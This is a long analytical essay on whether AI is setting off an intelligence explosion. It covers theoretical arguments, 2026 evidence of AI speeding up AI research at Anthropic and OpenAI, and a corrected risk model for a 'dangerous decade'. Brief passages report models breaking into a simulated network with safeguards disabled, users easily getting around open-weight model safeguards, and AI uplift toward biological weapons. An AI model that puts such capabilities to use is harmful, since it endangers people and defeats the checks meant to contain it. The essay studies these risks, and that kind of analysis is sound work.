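Physical and institutional obstacles can lower the level AI finally reaches or delay its arrival. Ord separates ceilings on ability from limits on how fast it can rise. Suppose that ability first doubles in a year and that each later doubling takes half as long as the last. With a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level, AI gets there in about two years, just as fast as it would without one, and then stops. With no ceiling but a minimum of three months per doubling, AI takes three and a half years to become 1,000 times as capable and six years to become a million times as capable.

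Besides the limits that chips and training data could impose, Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not forecast a chaotic system far ahead. Recent progress has relied heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks AI's ability might level off on tasks without such a check. If so, AI could become almost infinitely efficient and still be worse than people at some intellectual work.

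Thorstad emphasises the physical limits of chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts suggest a limit for today's kind of chip, but not necessarily for computing in general. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed per computation fell about ten-trillion-fold between ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, and a desktop machine of 2015.

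Factories, power stations and long training runs would mostly slow the acceleration, but a shortage of computing power for experiments might stop it. Chan and colleagues report that, on the little evidence available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power would not stop it. They already extrapolate from very small models, though tests at that scale may reveal little about what works in the largest ones. The most important gap in the evidence is probably whether small experiments are enough, because the answer could determine whether a software explosion happens at all.

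A shortage of data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite forecasts that text on the Internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research also offers quick feedback, whereas biology often requires slow and expensive work in the physical world. An explosion could therefore begin in AI research and reach other fields much later.

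The acceleration could also slow if investors stop funding it. Wachter and Wachter note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. A financial collapse would slow the hardware loops most, since improving software on existing chips takes much less new investment.

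Regulation could slow the acceleration or stop it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period, which would slow it. A lasting ban on systems above some level would stop it at that level. Vinge thought competition made such restraint hopeless, though nothing in the mathematics of the loop rules it out. Chan and colleagues take the competitive pressure seriously enough to recommend tools for checking whether rivals comply.

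### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers allowed for such restraint in the argument for a singularity that he published in 2010. He called a machine of human-level intelligence AI, and one more intelligent than any person AI+. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
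3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So before too long there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a much slower timetable than Vinge's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His examples include disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of desire to build the machines, and active prevention by people or by the machines themselves. A successful ban would be a defeater, so it would not refute his argument, which covers only what would happen without one. He treats diminishing returns and limits on intelligence separately, as reasons why the premises might be false.

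The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the fiftieth is 117 times as intelligent as the starting system. If the gain instead shrinks by a tenth each time, from 10% to 9%, then 8.1% and so on, no generation is ever three times as intelligent as the starting system.

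Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many generations. He also argues that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. And he doubts that Turing's advantage in design ability was small.

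These criticisms are right, so Chalmers offers very little support for the proportionality thesis. But the case for an explosion no longer depends on the Turing example. Ho and Whitfill address the same question with estimates based on years of data on AI research, though these also cover only the early part of the curve.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad also examines the case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom proposed that

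rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each further gain requires. An intelligence explosion follows if optimisation power is high while recalcitrance stays low. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

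Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer could quickly simplify the copy to make it run faster, and a system trained on a small database could learn from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both scenarios plausible but sees no reason to think such gains would continue for long. Bostrom himself conceded that improvements to copied brains might soon run into diminishing returns. Thorstad argues that other parts of Bostrom's case merely restate the hope of an explosion or misread historical trends. The formula has the same weakness as the simplest growth equation, because its result depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes, and examples of easy early gains don't show how it would change later.

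Behind these criticisms is Thorstad's view that the hypothesis's defenders bear the burden of proof. As he defines it, the hypothesis predicts accelerating growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this improbable at the outset, so he thinks people should give it low credence until its defenders produce many excellent arguments. As an illustration, he notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity, exponential growth in intelligence requires even faster growth in hardware capacity.

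An unmet burden of proof justifies doubt, but Thorstad makes the stronger claim that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His five reasons for scepticism don't establish that, and he acknowledges that they don't make an explosion physically impossible. How improbable an explosion seems at the outset also depends on what it is compared with. Sustained hyperbolic growth is rare, as world population shows, and Modis would expect any such curve to become an S-curve. But exponential improvement over many orders of magnitude has been normal in computing for decades.

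Thorstad discussed later replies in an interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, recorded in October 2025. He acknowledged that some researchers had built models that contradict his conclusions, but complained that others had retreated to a "weak" singularity hypothesis, which predicts neither the acceleration nor machines vastly more intelligent than people. He regards this as a different claim that needs its own discussion.

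Chan and colleagues defend an intermediate claim, that AI would speed up its own development enough to fit years of progress into months or less. Thorstad's points about physical limits and the rarity of sustained hyperbolic growth are much weaker objections to this claim, because a burst of that size could end long before AI reached any physical limit. The burst still might not happen if returns to research were lower than Ho and Whitfill estimate, if useful experiments needed ever more computing power, or if people remained essential to a large part of the work. The estimates of returns slightly favour an explosion, while the other two possibilities remain open.

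## Is AI development accelerating itself now?

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. The most detailed account from a leading laboratory is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March it surveyed 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

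Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a larger project, agents running on Claude studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97%. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

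Claude is weaker at choosing what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see the rest of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

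OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, measured where the agents still do badly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. The two announcements are compatible only if the "intern" completes its longer tasks just some of the time, since the agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

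### From faster tasks to faster progress

None of these numbers measures the pace of AI progress. Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller amount, because coding is only part of a researcher's work and researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Faster research then speeds up AI progress by even less, because developers make models more capable by training them with more computing power as well as by improving the software.

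Suppose that coding was half of a researcher's work and is now eight times as fast. If extra code can't substitute for the other work, research labour becomes 1.8 times as productive (the harmonic mean of 8 and 1). If it partly can, labour becomes 2.8 times as productive (the geometric mean). Suppose also that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in the search for better software. If that computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of software progress is multiplied by only the square root of the labour gain, which is 1.3 or 1.7. If software and training hardware each used to contribute half of all progress, and the hardware pace is unchanged, overall progress is about 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast as before.

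| Reported gain | Research labour | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the code, poor substitutes | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 8 times the code, partial substitutes | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 times the output (Anthropic staff, March) | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 times (Anthropic staff, autumn) | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The last row uses a figure from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra ran the same kind of calculation backwards, starting with a doubling of overall progress and working out how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve it. Software would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because the hardware contribution hasn't sped up. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, then squared it to estimate that labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy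 ideas sooner, so labour productivity has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

Ten times the labour, in this sense, is much more than ten times the staff, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Self-reports are weak evidence of such a large increase. Anthropic itself cites research in which software developers overestimated how much AI helped them, so the closeness of 10 and 12 shouldn't count for much.

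### Has overall progress sped up?

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

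Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would be measurement error.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's staff confidently rule out one other cause, a quicker rise in the computing power used for training. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have raised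 it to about 1.3 times.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the models on sale also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace. But a single jump fits poorly once unreleased models are included, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. So progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, but the size of the change and AI's share of it are much less certain.

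Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said in a public document that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. The measurement is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be scientifically meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

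### How strong is the feedback?

AI could take over most of the coding and double the pace of AI development once, with no further speedup, so a doubled pace doesn't show that development will keep accelerating. The pace will keep rising after full automation only if r, as Forethought defines it, exceeds 1, meaning that software more than doubles each time total research effort doubles.

In their 2025 essay for Forethought, Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had become more efficient with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They measured efficiency mostly by the computing power that a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. These are some of the doubling times they collected:

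| Kind of AI | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 15–16 months |
| Translation | 4–6 months |
| The board game Go | 4 months |
| Language models, training | 8 months (range 5–14) |
| Language models, cost of running | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson gave the language models the most weight. The eight-month figure is probably too slow because it leaves out improvements that come after the main training, and the 3.6-month figure is probably too fast because it includes cheaper hardware. They settled on about six months and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

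With this method, r is the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of software. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every nine months. If software doubled every six months, r would be 1.5. But the range of 5 to 14 months for training language models gives an r anywhere from 1.8 down to 0.6, so uncertainty about software's doubling time alone could put r on either side of the threshold. Ho and Whitfill's newer estimates, 1.2 to 1.9, are all above it.

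Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, finds a much weaker loop. In September, he calculated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself (Naam, 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from what counts as an input to research. Eth and Davidson count people, while Naam stresses that keeping up the pace has taken exponentially more resources of every kind. Suppose, for example, that computing power for experiments doubled every six months, the number of researchers doubled every nine, and the two were equally important. Total research effort would then double every 7.2 months, and r would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, still above the threshold. But in an explosion driven by software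 alone, the supply of chips is fixed and only the labour half of the input grows, which lowers the effective r to 0.6, below the threshold.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, the strength goes back up to 1.2 and progress accelerates. In this example, the same historical data therefore lead to opposite predictions, depending on whether researchers can keep learning from smaller or more efficient experiments.

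Naam also argues that impressive measured gains in AI bring sharply diminishing returns. Software that is twice as efficient need not be twice as useful to a researcher. If only a quarter of each efficiency gain carries over into research, a strength of 0.6 becomes 0.15, which is inside Naam's range. These numbers are not Naam's own inputs, but they illustrate how the two sides could reach such different estimates.

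When Naam wrote in September, he could also point out that no acceleration was visible. METR's report six weeks later weakened that argument, but it doesn't settle how strong the loop is, because even a weak loop can produce one large speed-up when AI takes over many tasks within a year or two. A better test would be whether the pace rises again in 2027 while computing power grows at its old rate. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent such a rise, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

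### What a time horizon measures

Many claims of acceleration rely on METR's time horizon. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Anthropic reports that horizons now double about every four months, down from every seven. Its examples are 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. These three hand-picked models can't establish a trend in either direction. Taken alone, they would suggest that growth is slowing, since the first increase is about 22-fold and the second is eightfold.

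A bigger problem, as Ord points out, is that a horizon can go to infinity without the system becoming infinitely capable, or even as intelligent as a person. The measure works somewhat like an engineer's "mean time between failures". Suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work:

| Chance of getting through an hour | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 hours |
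| 99% | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 100% | Infinite |

Each row except the last removes nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes and makes the horizon about ten times as long. For the same model, a plot of the horizon could therefore curve towards a finite-time singularity while a plot of the success rate shows a line approaching 100%. At the supposed singularity, the model would only be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test. It might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas, which the test doesn't cover.

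METR's measure was also limited by its longest tasks, which took people 16 hours, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, although METR had to estimate how long some of them would take a person. The models were weaker at work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful.

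The gap looks much wider in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared records from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's data, requiring 80% success instead of 50%. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

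A horizon of twelve minutes at 80% success is surprisingly short for agents that finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. If their chance of failing were the same in every hour, a three-hour horizon at 50% success would mean about one hour at 80%. They must therefore fail at many short tasks. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, as Naam discusses, and if a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect system could not get above 80%. The internal figures are a good reason to distrust extrapolations from benchmarks, but they are an imperfect measure of ability. Naam's more important finding about acceleration is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

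The choice of scale also affects forecasts. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion. In its first model, the group used time horizons to predict when a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that nobody knows which horizon marks that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the programmers. This measure is more closely related to self-improvement, but it relies on the kind of estimate that staff tend to exaggerate.

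### What do the mathematical breakthroughs show?

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists it with other results from the same autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs, five hours apart, that VP is not VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P does not equal NP. OpenAI also proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows no faster than about n^2.25, down from the previous record of about n^2.37.

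Bauschard is most struck by the speed. In August Claude improved a known bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis but did not prove the hypothesis itself. The published proof followed three months later, a very short gap for a problem that had been open for more than 160 years. Results like these make it very hard to argue that AI only rearranges what people already know.

AI research differs from mathematics in two ways that affect how fast AI can accelerate its own development. First, computers can check formal proofs, but only some AI research gives such clear feedback. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code is one example. When researchers choose a research direction, the results may take months to arrive and remain hard to interpret. Second, mathematics needs no laboratory, so a system that thinks faster can prove things faster, while a new training method has to wait for hardware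 to test it on. The mathematical breakthroughs are therefore strong evidence that AI can find new ideas when answers are quick to check, but little evidence of how fast the whole process of AI research can go.

The theorems do not necessarily improve AI directly, either. The new bound lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI, from 2.37 to 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that would cut the number of operations by a factor of three if nothing else changed. But the exponent only describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large. Engineers never used the earlier record-holding methods because their overheads outweighed the savings at any practical size.

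### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecasts anyway, largely because progress in mathematics had been so quick. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. This is a reasonable response to having underestimated AI, but it assumes that the rest of AI research will resemble mathematics.

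The AI Futures Project moved its forecast further, and for a different reason. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's earliest forecasts, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group calculated from METR's figures that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

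The new forecast therefore depends heavily on two of METR's numbers, a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI. The 80% share is a guess, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine the main evidence for it. If the true speed-up due to AI is 1.3 instead of 1.7, much of the reason for changing the forecast disappears. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, although they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

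OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because companies set targets partly to motivate staff and investors. But OpenAI met its September 2026 goal on time, by its own measurements.

Others expect a much longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, defined as one that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These estimates conflict less with the AI Futures forecast than the dates suggest, since a company could replace its AI researchers well before AI surpassed every expert in every field. The two sides disagree mainly about how long AI would take to get from the first of these milestones to the second, and so about the strength of the loop.

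### Has the singularity begun?

Bauschard argues that the singularity has already begun. AI is producing new knowledge, some of that knowledge helps to build better AI, and this loop is "what the word Singularity was always about". The loop exists, but by this standard the singularity began at least ten years ago. Ord's examples of AI improving AI include a 2016 system that found better methods for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a faster way to multiply matrices. Hardly anyone claimed then that a singularity had begun, because the effect on the overall pace of AI development was small.

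Altman's December remark that the singularity is near fits OpenAI's evidence better than his July remark that it had arrived. The company wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in its agents' work. An intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to speed up the next. So far the public evidence is of roughly one doubling of the pace at one company over about a year.

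## Why would the last years before a singularity be the most dangerous?

AI can be dangerous without setting off an intelligence explosion. Several writers argue that the danger is greatest in the last years before a singularity, when technology is already speeding up but nothing yet exists that could keep it under control. Their main concern is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They argue that the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet, will be higher in those years than at any time before or after.

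The argument has six premises:

1. Destructive tools become more powerful and cheaper.
2. More people can use them.
3. Several such technologies mature at about the same time.
4. Institutions go on responding at a human pace.
5. Rival companies and countries race, so none of them can afford to wait.
6. No superintelligence or global system of control yet exists that could prevent a disaster.

Stronger tools, more users, slow institutions and racing would all make the coming years more dangerous than the past, but they don't explain why the danger would ever fall. The claim that these years will be the most dangerous also requires a separate prediction that effective protection will arrive with the singularity or soon after it.

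In *Preparing for the 21st Century Existential Risks*, David LePoire of Argonne National Laboratory reaches a similar conclusion from long-run history. Earlier transitions, such as those to farming and industry, happened slowly across fairly independent regions, so a failure in one need not have ruined the others. The present one is fast and global, and LePoire warns that humanity may get only one chance at it. Later transitions might be less critical because the pace of change would slow. LePoire relies partly on the record of historical milestones, which is too weak to date a singularity, but a global transition would leave no region unaffected whenever it happened.

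### Stronger tools in more hands

Computer security provides the clearest recent evidence of growing destructive ability. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) describes tests by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, on a simulated company network. The institute had the network's security design reviewed and planted no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute put the median cost at $168. However, it had switched off the model's safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, so the result doesn't establish what an ordinary customer could do to a well-defended company.

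Safeguards on closed models offer less protection once open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have similar abilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. They also cost much less to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards. But the AI Security Institute, which made the comparison, cautions that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

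Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers weapons that could arrive sooner if AI does the research, including engineered diseases and swarms of tiny drones. It estimates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Rapid industrial growth could also multiply existing weapons, such as nuclear warheads. AI would speed up work on many of these at once, so the risks would overlap in time. If four technologies each carried an independent 10% risk of catastrophe over a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%.

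More users are a danger only if some of them want to do harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that ability and motive have so far tended not to go together. People skilled enough to build a biological weapon usually have years of training, a promising career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill large numbers of others usually lack the skill and discipline. An AI system that could guide an average person through the work would remove that protection. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

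Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people who would gain most from such help may never use it, because a biological attack takes months of patient work, could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at chosen victims. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious when "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

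Suppose five million people were able to carry out an attack, and each had a one in a hundred million chance per year of doing so. The chance of an attack would be about 5% in one year and 22% over five. Nobody knows the real chance per person, so this example only illustrates the reasoning. An attack that killed millions would also be far short of extinction.

### Slow institutions and fast rivals

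Forethought illustrates the gap between technical and institutional speed by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. If people also thought and talked ten times faster, events would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up more than people and institutions do. Forethought compares it to a century of normal technical progress during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

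Suppose a law takes five years to draft, pass and put into force. A technology that doubles in power every two years will be about six times as powerful when the law takes effect as it was when drafting began. One that doubles every six months will be about a thousand times as powerful.

The argument requires only that institutions speed up less than technology does. That is plausible, because elections, court cases and negotiations all involve people who need time to understand a problem and agree on an answer. Assuming that institutions won't speed up at all would be extreme, since governments sometimes act within days in an emergency, and Forethought expects that AI advisers could help them significantly.

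Competition makes it hard to use even the time that is available. Amodei thinks that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Competition also affects small decisions. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models they make up nearly 5% of the cost of running the system, which a competitor can save by leaving them out.

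A race between countries can be dangerous even when the technology is defensive. Forethought gives the example of a nuclear power that develops missile defences good enough to stop any retaliation. That country could then attack without fear, and if it expected its rivals to build the same defences soon, it might feel pressure to strike while it had the advantage.

Amodei finds facing so many risks at once especially daunting because reducing one can worsen another. Developing AI slowly and carefully could let authoritarian states get ahead, while surveillance strict enough to stop every terrorist could support a dictatorship. He still thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. Amodei runs an AI company, so he has an interest in believing that nobody can stop the race to build AI, but Vinge, who did not run one, reached the same view in 1993.

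### The "dangerous decade" model

One attempt to turn these concerns into a probability is a draft paper by two researchers on global risks. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, start with a fixed number of "agents", meaning people or groups with access to a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. If there are n agents, each with a probability p of causing one in any year, the chance of getting through T years is

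survival = (1 − p)^(nT)

If 100 agents each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative risk reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after about 3,000 years.

Shovelain and Turchin then let the number of agents grow exponentially, because falling prices put dangerous equipment within reach of more people. They calculate the risk after t years as

risk = 1 − 0.99999^(t × e^(0.5t))

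This gives about 1.5% in year 10, 38% in year 16 and 99% in year 20. Almost all the danger falls between years 10 and 20, which they call the "dangerous decade". For illustration, they set year 10 at 2020, so the decade ends in 2030.

The formula contains two mistakes. First, it multiplies the elapsed time by the final number of agents, as if all of them had been active from the start. In year 20 there are about 22,000 agents, and the formula counts 20 years of activity for each, although half of them appeared in the last year and a half. It therefore overstates the hazard accumulated by year 20 tenfold.

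The right method is to multiply the chances of surviving each year, so that agents count only from the time they appear. The draft includes an equation that does this, but in an unresolved note beside it, someone asks why it has a product sign and why they can't simply substitute the growing number of agents into the original formula. The published figures come from that substitution.

The second mistake concerns speed. The text assumes that the number of agents doubles every two years, but e^(0.5t) doubles every 1.4 years.

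If there is one agent at the start and the number grows at a rate k, the accumulated hazard H and the risk are

H = p × (e^(kt) − 1) / k

risk = 1 − e^(−H)

For a true two-year doubling, k is 0.347. Here are the results of correcting only the sum, and then both mistakes, with p still at one in 100,000:

| Year | Published formula | Correct sum, 1.4-year doubling | Correct sum, 2-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
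| 10 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 24% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 36% | 3% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | 99.5% | 15% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 61% |
| 35 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99.5% |

With both corrections, the risk takes about 9 years to climb from 10% to 90%, compared with 5.5 in the published formula, and about 16 years to go from 1% to 95%, compared with 10. The dangerous period is later and longer than Shovelain and Turchin thought, but still short by historical standards.

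### What survives the correction

In this model, the length of the dangerous period depends on how fast the agents multiply and hardly at all on how dangerous each one is. For the risk to rise from 10% to 90%, the accumulated hazard has to grow 22-fold, which takes about four and a half doublings. A single improvement in safety can delay this rise but can't stop it. Making every agent ten times safer delays it by only 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years.

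The doubling time is therefore the most important number, and two years is a guess based on the price of computing. Shovelain and Turchin also suggest that halving a price might triple the number of people who can pay it, judging by the distribution of wealth in the United States. If prices halved every two years, the number of agents would then double about every 1.3 years, and the risk would again climb from 10% to 90% in less than six years. But not everyone who can afford the equipment would be able to cause a catastrophe with it.

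Measurements of AI ability can't supply the doubling time either, because longer tasks don't imply a proportional increase in the number of people who could destroy civilisation. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task the best AI models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Using that figure as the doubling time in the model would shorten the rise from 10% to 90% to 21 months.

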